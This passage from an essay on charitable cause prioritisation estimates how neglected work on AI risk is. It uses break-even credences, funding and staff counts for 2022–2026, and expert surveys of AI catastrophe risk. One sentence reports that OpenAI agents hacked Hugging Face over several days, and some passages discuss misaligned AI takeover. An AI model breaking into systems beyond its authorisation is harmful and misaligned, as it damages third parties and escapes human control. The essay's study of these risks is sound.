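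The probability that AI is highly important and spending is low is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability that AI is not highly important and spending is low is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Her new credence that AI is highly important is therefore 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%.

Whether this changes her ranking depends on the break-even credence. The cases below assume, as before, that AI and the alternative are equally tractable and that AI work is worthless if AI is not highly important.

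| AI's importance, relative to the alternative's | AI's resources, relative to the alternative's | Break-even credence | AI's rank at 30% | AI's rank at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | one fifth | 2% | First | First |
| twice | half | 25% | First | Second |
| twice | four fifths | 40% | Second | Second |

The ranking reverses only in the middle case. In the top case, her credence would fall below 2% only if low spending were more than 21 times as likely if AI were unimportant as if it were important. Few people trust the judgment of philanthropists and governments that much. Treating neglect as evidence is therefore a serious problem for someone whose ranking was already close, but a minor one for someone who thinks AI is ten times as important as the alternative and gets a fifth as much money.

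Whether she should have hoped to find low or high spending depends on how much the two differ. High spending has a probability of 0.6 if AI is highly important and 0.2 if it isn't, so finding it would have raised her credence that AI is highly important to 56%, about 3.2 times the 18% she ended up with. If high spending is ten times low spending, the next dollar still does about three times as much expected good when spending is low, because the tenfold difference in neglectedness outweighs the lower credence. If high spending is only twice low spending, she should have hoped for high spending.

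She must also avoid lowering her credence twice for the same neglect. Many people settle on a credence about AI when they already know that few people work on it. If her 30% takes this into account, it should stay at 30%.

### Whether anyone had looked

The figures of 0.4 and 0.8 depend on a more basic guess about whether funders ever examined AI risk. Suppose that funders who examine it have a 0.2 probability of spending little if it is highly important and a 0.9 probability if it isn't. Suppose also that funders who never examine it have a 0.95 probability of spending little in either case. The donor again starts with a 30% probability that AI risk is highly important, and then sees low spending.

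| Chance that funders examined AI risk | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 9% |

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky describes how he answered this question. In 2007 he met people who were worried about AI and who recommended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group working on the problem. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the group. He took this as the most important fact about it, and assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. By 2012 he thought the main counterargument was that powerful AI might work as a tool that provides information, instead of as an agent that acts on its own.

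After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of seeming unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to learn whether the inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now". Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a lot of favourable attention. He found the criticisms weak, and saw no researcher use his argument about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 settled the question for him.

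Karnofsky (2016) concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. The subject mixed technical and social questions and didn't bear on any problem that researchers in a branch of computer science were trying to solve, so the experts' silence was not an informed rejection.

This is good evidence about the years before 2015, though Karnofsky relied partly on friends' impressions and says he isn't certain he was right to change his mind. Finding that nobody had looked only removes a reason to think AI unimportant, so in the table it returns the donor's credence to 30% but no higher. Karnofsky was looking for arguments that the danger wasn't real, but people could have accepted the danger and still stayed away because they saw nothing useful to do. The neglect would then be evidence of low tractability.

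If each funder ignores AI because the others do, and assumes they have good reasons, a hundred funders who stay away provide little more evidence than the first few. Karnofsky's early reaction shows how a careful person can follow the others.

### Reasons for neglect that have nothing to do with value

A donor can still give a cause most of the credit for being neglected if she knows why it is neglected and the reason is unrelated to how much good more money would do. People who rank AI first usually give three such reasons for the neglect of AI safety: future people can't pay for their own protection, safety is a public good, and the subject sounded strange.

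Future people still have no money or votes, so by 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb, a donor who values them more than society does should expect her money to do proportionally more good for them. But *Neglectedness and impact* (80,000 Hours, 2014) limits the rule to opportunities that other people almost consider worth taking, because one that nobody else would consider could be arbitrarily bad. The donor should also compare her values with those of the person who cares least about the cause but still funds it, not with the average person's. If the people already funding work on AI care about future people as much as she does, she has no advantage over them.

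In the comments on GiveWell's post, Karnofsky added that if an opportunity looks wonderful only because one's values are extremely different from everyone else's, that is a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to doubt those values. Tomasik replied that this depends on how much one expects other people's moral views to track the same thing as one's own. A donor who thinks morality is largely a matter of taste can ignore Karnofsky's point.

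This first reason can't fully explain the neglect, because AI could also kill people who are alive now. Someone who counts only present people still needs to know why those people, who have money and votes, spend so little on protecting themselves.

The usual answer is that safety is a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets may provide too little of it because a company pays the full cost of safety measures but can't capture all the benefits. Suppose a precaution would cost a company $100 million and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, of which $50 million would fall on the company. The total benefit would be a hundred times the cost, but the company would expect to lose $50 million by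 taking the precaution. *Stress externalities more in AI safety pitches* makes the same point about catastrophes, whose harm would fall almost entirely on the rest of the world and on future generations. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) notes that even someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future may gain more than she loses by running such a risk.

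This explains the behaviour of companies and small countries better than that of the largest states. Blomquist and colleagues cite the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it even if nobody else contributes. The United States looks like such a member. By the earlier calculation, AI work could save American lives for far less than the government is willing to pay, so it need not wait for other countries. If it spends little, its officials must doubt the risk, doubt that money would help, or have failed to think about it.

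Disbelief may matter more than free-riding among AI developers too. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that everyone in the AI race would like to slow down but can't do so alone. He says many of those involved don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them. If he is right, some of the neglect reflects the judgement of people who know a lot about AI, and a doubter should take that into account. She can discount their judgement because people who profit from a technology have a motive to think it safe, but it is still harder to dismiss than neglect by people who had never heard the argument.

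The public-good explanation also fits some kinds of safety work better than others. A company gains customers by making its systems follow instructions reliably, so it will pay for that work itself. It gains much less from publishing evidence that its own systems are dangerous. Small budgets for work that nobody can sell are therefore weaker evidence that the work has little value, and a donor can look for projects there first.

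The third reason has faded most. Before 2015, a funder could ignore AI risk because it sounded like science fiction. According to *Best practices already exist*, 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, split almost evenly between the two parties. That is only about 7% of Congress, but a foundation or ministry that declines to fund AI safety today has probably heard the case for it. A donor should therefore move down the last table as the years pass, because a low budget was almost no evidence about the cause's importance in 2010 but would be a real reason for doubt now.

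### When others begin to take AI seriously

When experts, companies and governments start to worry about AI, a doubter has reason to raise her credence, but the money they spend also makes the cause less neglected. Karnofsky noticed this in 2015, after a large gift from Elon Musk closely followed the reception of *Superintelligence*. He wondered whether the events that persuaded him had persuaded so many others that AI was "no longer promising just as I saw the case for it". Open Philanthropy studied the field for about a year before he concluded that it was still an outstanding opportunity.

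Under logarithmic returns, AI becomes a better place to give if the donor's credence grows by a larger factor than AI's resources do. Because a credence can't exceed 100%, hers can grow by a factor of at most 50 if it starts at 2%, and at most 1.25 if it starts at 80%.

In the next example, experts and governments are four times as likely to grow more concerned about AI if it is highly important as if it isn't, and the resources devoted to this cause triple.

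| Credence before | Credence after | Change in the value of AI's next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | up 26% |
| 30% | 63% | down 30% |
| 80% | 94% | down 61% |

The same news makes AI more attractive to the sceptic and less attractive to the believer. Neither has to change her ranking, because the believer may have started far above her break-even credence and the sceptic far below hers. If returns diminish more slowly, with η at 0.5, the donor who started at 30% also finds AI about 22% more attractive than before.

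People often notice only one of the two effects. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argued that AI risk is no longer neglected, because major companies, other organisations and some governments take it very seriously. The commenter did not mention that their seriousness is also evidence that the risk is real. The commenter also counted the study of AI at almost every university as attention to the risk, although most AI research isn't about making AI safe.

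Concern can grow long before budgets do. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, a June 2023 discussion of AI safety, Carl Shulman, one of the people who first made the case for AI work to Karnofsky, wrote that one should watch whether media attention led more than a few hundred people to work on the problem itself. He noted that Congress had rejected a good bill on pandemic prevention as a low priority even after Covid-19, which might have seemed certain to end the neglect of that problem. As long as attention is ahead of spending, a doubter can raise her credence in the case for AI work without lowering AI's score for neglectedness. This may have been true of AI in 2023, but spending has grown since then, and current figures are needed to tell how far it has caught up.

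## How neglected work on AI risk is now

Funding for work on AI risk has recently grown much faster than the number of people doing it. One large funder expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, while the workforce roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. There is no agreed total for either, so anyone using the break-even formula has to estimate one by combining figures with different definitions.

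### How many people work on it

In 2022 Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. He went through a database of organisations and guessed what share of each one's staff did such work. He left out people still training for it, people who only wrote about it, and people working on AI ethics or more ordinary safety problems. About two thirds of those he counted did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy or advocacy.

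80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI. It starts from a 2025 count of 1,100, which it thinks may be too low because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend. This is an informed guess based on his knowledge of the organisations.

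| Date | People | Who is in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | People working directly on existential risk from AI (Hilton) |
| 2022 | 400 | People working on technical and non-technical AI safety |
| 2025 | 1,100 | The same, in an update by the same person |
| Current | A few thousand | People focused on the most important AI risks, whoever employs them (80,000 Hours) |

Much of the tenfold growth from 300 people to, say, 3,000 would come from a looser definition. The middle two rows give a fairer comparison, in which the total grew by a factor of 2.75 in three years. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy, governance and advocacy grew fivefold, from 100 to 500.

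### Who belongs in the count

The 2025 count lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which together make up about a seventh of the technical researchers. Among government bodies, it lists 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures are one person's estimates from public websites. The count includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic.

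Readers said the list left out some people and wrongly included others. A researcher at a Berkeley centre said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and thought that many Chinese groups and university researchers were missing. Someone at a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list guessed that only a quarter of them did relevant work. The list probably omits more people than it wrongly includes, since several readers named groups or whole fields that were missing.

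In the break-even formula, R should include all of this work, whoever pays for it, because a charity's researchers don't need to solve a problem that a company's researchers have already solved. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the charity that owns part of OpenAI, that AI companies invest substantial resources in model safety, but he gives no figure. If companies spend as much on it as everyone else combined, a donor who leaves out their spending gets a break-even credence half as high as it should be.

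Some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell. A commenter on Hilton's article gave the examples of interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and robustness, which makes a model behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Both make companies more confident about releasing their systems, and companies have commercial reasons to fund both. Hilton agreed that people should worry about this, but he doubted that a world without such research would be safer. One of his colleagues granted that the problem is less tractable because it is difficult to tell helpful work from harmful work.

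Leaving useless research out of R gives a donor the right estimate only if she can recognise the useful work and fund nothing else. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year but only $400 million of it reduces the risk. Entering $400 million makes the next dollar look 2.5 times as valuable as entering the full $1 billion would. But if she can't tell which work is useful, on average only 40 cents of her dollar will do any good, which exactly cancels the gain.

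An older estimate suggests that the number of people working on AI risk could depend heavily on which work is counted. After talking to various researchers, one effective altruist thought that fewer than 200 people worked full-time on AI safety and that fewer than 50 were doing promising work on the existential risk.

### How much money there is

A single funder now commits far more to work on AI risk than the $50 million that Hilton estimated the whole world spent in 2020. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports these figures:

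| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. AI's share of its giving is also growing. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, while the AI portfolio more than doubled.

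A commitment from Coefficient Giving can cover more than one year of spending. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, covers two. If grantees spend every commitment evenly over two years, starting in the year of the grant, they will spend about $675 million of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026. If they take three years, they will spend about $505 million, which is still at least ten times Hilton's figure for the whole world in 2020.

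The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*, reports that its stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that it granted only about $41 million that year. The foundation then announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

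Most of the $1 billion is for work other than reducing AI risk. It covers curing diseases, jobs and community programmes as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience. In mid-2026 Zaremba said the foundation was finalising over $130 million in AI resilience grants, divided among protection from engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. If a quarter of that went to model safety, it would be about $33 million, a thirtieth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

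The founders and staff of Anthropic are another potential source of funding. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Forbes* estimated at about $3.7 billion each. On that estimate, the pledges total about $21 billion. A funding round in February then valued the company at $380 billion, about twice its earlier valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* If the founders' stakes rose in proportion, the pledges would be worth around $43 billion. Staff have separately pledged shares "worth billions at current prices", according to a letter from chief executive Dario Amodei quoted by NDTV.

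The pledges don't commit anyone to funding AI safety. In his letter, Amodei warned about extreme concentrations of wealth, and his examples of successful giving were the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad. If half of the $21 billion went to AI risk over ten years, it would add about $1 billion a year. The same money given to global health would make AI risk slightly more neglected by comparison.

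A reasonable round estimate of spending on AI risk in 2026 is $1 billion, including money from Coefficient Giving, other donors and governments, and some company research. This is twenty times Hilton's estimate for 2020. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher, especially if companies spend heavily on safety.

### Which comparisons matter

The break-even formula compares AI's total resources with those of another cause. Based on the earlier figures for global health, climate change and factory farming, AI's position has changed as follows.

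| Rival cause | Its annual spending | AI's spending in 2020, relative to the rival's | AI's spending in 2026, relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | About $300 billion | 1/6,000 | 1/300 |
| Climate change, US government only | About $8 billion | 1/160 | 1/8 |
| Factory farming | Under $100 million | At least half | At least 10 times |

The figures for rival causes are several years old, and some have certainly changed. Coefficient Giving is significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare and global health in 2026. But governments cut foreign aid in 2025, and GiveWell thinks those cuts have increased needs. If global health now has less money, AI's advantage from neglectedness is smaller than 300 to 1.

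A donor can't use one funder's budget in place of these totals. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends, which GiveWell expected to be a little over 10% of its giving that year. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are nearly six times as large, and more than six times its biosecurity grants so far. A donor can learn a lot about Coefficient Giving's priorities from these figures, but she can't conclude that malaria or biosecurity is more neglected than AI, because governments and other donors fund those causes too.

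Comparing staff numbers has the same weakness. 80,000 Hours points out that the World Health Organization alone employs over 8,000 people. That is a useful lower limit on the public health workforce, but to compare the value of one more worker in each field, a donor needs the totals for both and a view on how important and tractable each one is.

People also compare spending on safety with spending on building AI. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report in *The Information*, OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026. That one company's shortfall is 45 times the round figure for all work on AI risk. Hilton guessed that the world spent around £10 billion on advancing AI in 2020, over 200 times his figure for safety.

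This shows how little society spends on making AI safe compared with making it powerful, but it doesn't show what another dollar spent on safety would achieve. The formula doesn't include companies' spending on computer chips. If that spending doubled tomorrow, safety researchers would have just as many good projects left to do.

Spending on AI indirectly affects the marginal value of work on AI risk. It may bring dangerous systems sooner, which makes AI risk more important but leaves less time to reduce it. It also makes safety research more expensive. When companies offer researchers far more money, charities have to pay more for the same work, so each donated dollar funds less research. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent.

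### What the growth does to the break-even credence

If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changes, a tenfold increase in the resources for AI risk also raises the credence needed to rank it first by a factor of ten. The effect is easiest to see in a comparison with factory farming, which once had a similar budget. The table uses $100 million for factory farming, $50 million for AI risk in 2020 and $1 billion for AI risk in 2026.

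| AI's importance times tractability, relative to factory farming's | Break-even credence in 2020 | Break-even credence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% | 100% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | 1% |

A donor might have a 20% credence that AI's advocates are right, and think that if they are, AI would be ten times as valuable a cause as factory farming. She should have ranked AI first in 2020 but should rank it second now, only because AI risk budgets have grown. If she thinks AI would be a thousand times as valuable, she should still rank it first.

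The growth matters less if returns diminish more slowly. A twentyfold rise in resources multiplies the break-even credence by about 4.5 if η is 0.5, and by about 3 if η is 0.375. Tractability may also have improved, because researchers can now test their methods on capable AI systems. If a doubling of resources now solves three times as much of the problem as it would have in 2020, the break-even credence has risen about sevenfold instead of twentyfold.

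The field's growth also matters to a donor who compares AI with bednets directly, without using the size of either field. If she counts only people alive today, she ranks AI above bednets when the risk is above about 0.3%, assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of it. Suppose that assumption was right for a field spending $50 million a year. Adding $1 billion would double that field's resources more than four times, but would double them only once in a field that already has $1 billion. Under logarithmic returns, the next $1 billion should therefore remove only about 0.23% of the risk, which raises the break-even risk to about 1.4%. The skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38%, just above the old threshold and well below the new one.

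Some direct evidence suggests that good opportunities remain. Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own achievements are limited mainly by a lack of staff time. It also says that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Coefficient Giving has just tripled its budget, so it has an obvious reason to think the money is well spent. But if its account is right, an able new worker is worth more than the rise in spending suggests, and a small donor should look for good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed or declined.

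### Effort that has yet to arrive

Today's budget can make AI risk look more neglected than it is, because other people will work on the problem later. If a donor pays for a study that somebody else would have funded in three years, the later funder doesn't need to repeat it and can fund the next study on the list instead. The donor's money therefore adds the last and least valuable study that anyone funds before the danger arrives. So R should include the money people will spend by then, as well as the money they have already spent.

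Suppose people have spent $2 billion on AI risk so far, and will spend $1 billion next year and 50% more each year after that. The table shows how far a donor would overstate the value of her dollar if she counted only the $2 billion already spent. The last column assumes that each of those dollars achieves five times as much as one spent later.

| Time until the danger arrives | Later spending | Overstatement if all dollars achieve the same | Overstatement if early dollars achieve five times as much |
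|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.5 billion | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 years | $13 billion | 7.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 years | $113 billion | 58 times | 12 times |

Her break-even credence is too low by the same factor. Suppose she calculated a threshold of 2% from past spending alone and expects the danger in five years. The right figure is about 15% if timing doesn't matter and 4.6% if early money achieves five times as much. The correction is smaller for someone who expects powerful AI very soon, because little of the later money will arrive in time. It hardly applies to bednets, since next decade's nets don't replace this year's.

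Growth of 50% a year may be too low an estimate for the scenarios that matter most in the calculation. If AI proves as important as advocates of work on AI risk fear, many more people will probably notice the danger. Much of the potential funding is also held in shares of AI companies, by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and those shares could be worth far more if AI transforms the economy. If AI disappoints, the pledges may shrink, but there would be less need for them.

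AI systems might later do much of the work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that, once an AI can replace a human engineer, it may be feasible to run from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies. If such systems could do reliable safety research, the few thousand people working on AI risk today would be a tiny part of the total effort. Humans would still have to work out beforehand whether the systems' results could be trusted.

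Events in 2026 suggest that funders respond quickly to evidence of danger. Coefficient Giving cites AI's rapid progress and experts' shortened forecasts as reasons for its expansion. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Redwood is now among the groups with the fastest-growing budgets. Governments have been less consistent. 80,000 Hours describes the Trump administration as treating AI as a potential national security threat while seeming sceptical that it could cause a catastrophe.

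Coefficient Giving makes the main argument for acting before the later money comes. It expects a wave of new donations, though it is unsure how large or how soon, and wants organisations to be ready to use them well. Hiring and planning take time, so it thinks a dollar they receive today is worth more than one they receive in two years. Hilton likewise named a shortage of mentors as one reason the field had stayed small, and experienced mentors take time to train even when money is available.

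This is a good reason to count early money for more, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much more. With a premium of two instead of five, the overstatement over five years would be 4.3 times. The premium also varies between projects. Training researchers or founding an institute benefits a lot from an early start. A study of a particular AI model may be out of date within a year, and somebody with better tools could do it more cheaply later.

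### Neglected work within AI

William MacAskill argued in October 2025 that much of the neglected work on AI lies outside traditional AI safety. His examples include AI welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed), AI character (the values and dispositions that developers give their systems), and the concentration of power (a small group using AI to control everyone else). A donor who concludes that AI is too crowded may therefore be treating several problems as one.

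In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) gives several reasons for this shift. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected, partly because language models understand human requests quite well, and an additional person may be less useful now that more people work on it. Meanwhile, AI is advancing fast enough that governments may struggle to keep up but slowly enough for ambitious people to see what they could gain by controlling it. She also thinks the US federal government is unusually opposed to AI safety laws and respects the separation of powers less than people might have hoped.

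In a comment on her essay, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of power. He thinks the recent shift is partly a correction. Under logarithmic returns, one more worker does more good on AI safety only if AI safety is at least 10 to 100 times as important and tractable as preventing such concentrations of power. If η is 0.5, it need only be about 3 to 10 times as important and tractable.

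The invented figures below illustrate how an average can hide large differences between areas. They assume that the four areas are equally tractable and together make up the whole cause.

| Area | Share of AI's total importance | Share of AI's resources | Value of the next dollar, relative to the average for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 60% | 90% | 0.7 times |
| Concentration of power | 25% | 3% | 8.3 times |
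| AI character | 10% | 5% | 2 times |
| AI welfare | 5% | 2% | 2.5 times |

A donor who splits her money in the same proportions as everyone else gets average results. If she needs a 10% credence to rank AI as a whole above her best alternative, she needs about 15% for misalignment but only 1.2% for the concentration of power. These are credences that each problem is as important as assumed in the table, and she may find some of these assumptions much more believable than others.

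Few people doubt that these areas have little money, but they don't all rank near the top as priorities. In February 2026, MacAskill asked people at a summit on existential security where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Concentration of power came first and misalignment second. AI character and AI welfare came sixth and seventh, behind biological risks. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical. Still, their answers suggest that people who know these fields don't think a small budget is enough reason to work on something.

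Hutchinson is unsure how far to follow the shift, because extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most attempts to shape institutions or values fade within years or centuries. A dictator might fall, so preventing a dictatorship may matter much less in the long run than preventing extinction. MacAskill replies that misaligned AI probably wouldn't end civilisation either, since AI systems that took over would settle space. On his view, work on misalignment is partly an attempt to influence who guides the future, and it too depends on today's efforts having lasting effects. This weakens Hutchinson's reason for favouring work on misalignment, at least for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today has a simpler reason to favour that work, because an AI takeover seems more likely to kill those people than a human dictatorship does.

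The boundaries between these causes also affect how neglected each one looks. The OpenAI Foundation classifies protection against engineered pandemics as AI resilience, while Coefficient Giving classifies it as biosecurity, so the same grant could make either field look better funded. Other projects serve several areas at once. Hutchinson mentions protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who could expose both a dangerous system and an executive's attempt to seize power. A donor considering such a project should add up its benefits in both areas, and count the people already working on whistleblower protection instead of everyone who works on AI.

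## What probabilities people give to AI risk, and what they rank first

The break-even formula requires a credence as well as a budget, and a donor without a settled view may want to use the credence of people who know more. In surveys, people often estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and sometimes rate how high a priority AI should be, but neither answer is the probability that AI is the top cause.

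No published survey seems to have included a direct question about how likely AI is to be the top cause. Such a question would have to be something like how likely the next dollar is to do more good if spent on AI than on anything else. People's answers would depend on their views about tractability, neglectedness and future generations, as well as on how dangerous they think AI is.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

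AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analyzed the 1,580 who remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

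For the main question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A year earlier, in 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

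The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
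|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A donor has to weight these figures by how likely she thinks each scenario is. If she thinks the scenarios are equally likely and ignores everything in between, she gets about 6% by 2100.

The Institute also ran the 2022 tournament cited earlier, described in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median probability given there to a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. Even if they assume rapid progress, the 2026 experts are no more worried than the tournament's experts, although the two groups contain different people. AI researchers have grown more worried but this panel apparently hasn't, so it would be wrong to say that expert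 opinion as a whole is moving towards alarm.

People who work on AI risk give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former staff of AI companies.

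These people know the technology well, but many of them chose their jobs because they were worried. The interviewers also found them through their own contacts. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard is an extreme case of this selection, with an average estimate of 50.5% before the event began.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts thought that, if things continue as they are, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome could qualify by killing a million people or causing a financial loss of $100 billion, so this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the other surveys. A 10% chance of a million deaths means 100,000 expected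 deaths, compared with 800 million for a 10% chance of extinction.

The 2022 tournament shows the same effect within one group of people. Its experts thought the death of a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction, and its superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely.

The wording and setting of a survey also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", for instance by telling people to assume that AI will outperform humans at every task. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, which may have pulled their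 answers towards that number.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. It is hard to say which way its sample leans. If other sceptics refused to take part, as Dietterich did, the results are too high. But it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The researchers there who speak publicly tend to be worried, so the results may instead be too low.

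A more serious problem is that researchers contradict themselves. In the latest survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats a similar gap in an earlier survey as evidence of strong framing effects. If the wording can move researchers' dates by 56 years, their probabilities of extinction are probably unstable too, so the difference between 5% and 10% may mean little.

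Careful discussion doesn't remove the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%.

A donor who thinks each group equally likely to be right should use the average, about 10%, because expected value depends on averages. For the same reason, if she trusts all of AI Impacts' researchers equally, she should use their mean of 18.3% rather than their median of 10%. She might still prefer the median if she suspects that people gave the highest answers carelessly.

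### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI researchers keep moving their forecasts earlier. When AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Since every revision was in the same direction, the researchers should probably have made larger ones.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament (XPT) were also wrong on some questions that could soon be checked. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the price of computing power had already moved outside their 90% confidence interval. Their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had also failed, and it must have been too low, because a record can only rise.

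More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. Yet its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence. That date uses a demanding definition and assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives this century.

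The panel's figures put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, which is a reason to distrust a low estimate that depends on slow progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress a 90% chance gets a risk of 2.8%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the risk rises to 6%. Being wrong about speed can therefore make her estimate several times too low, but not a hundred times too low.

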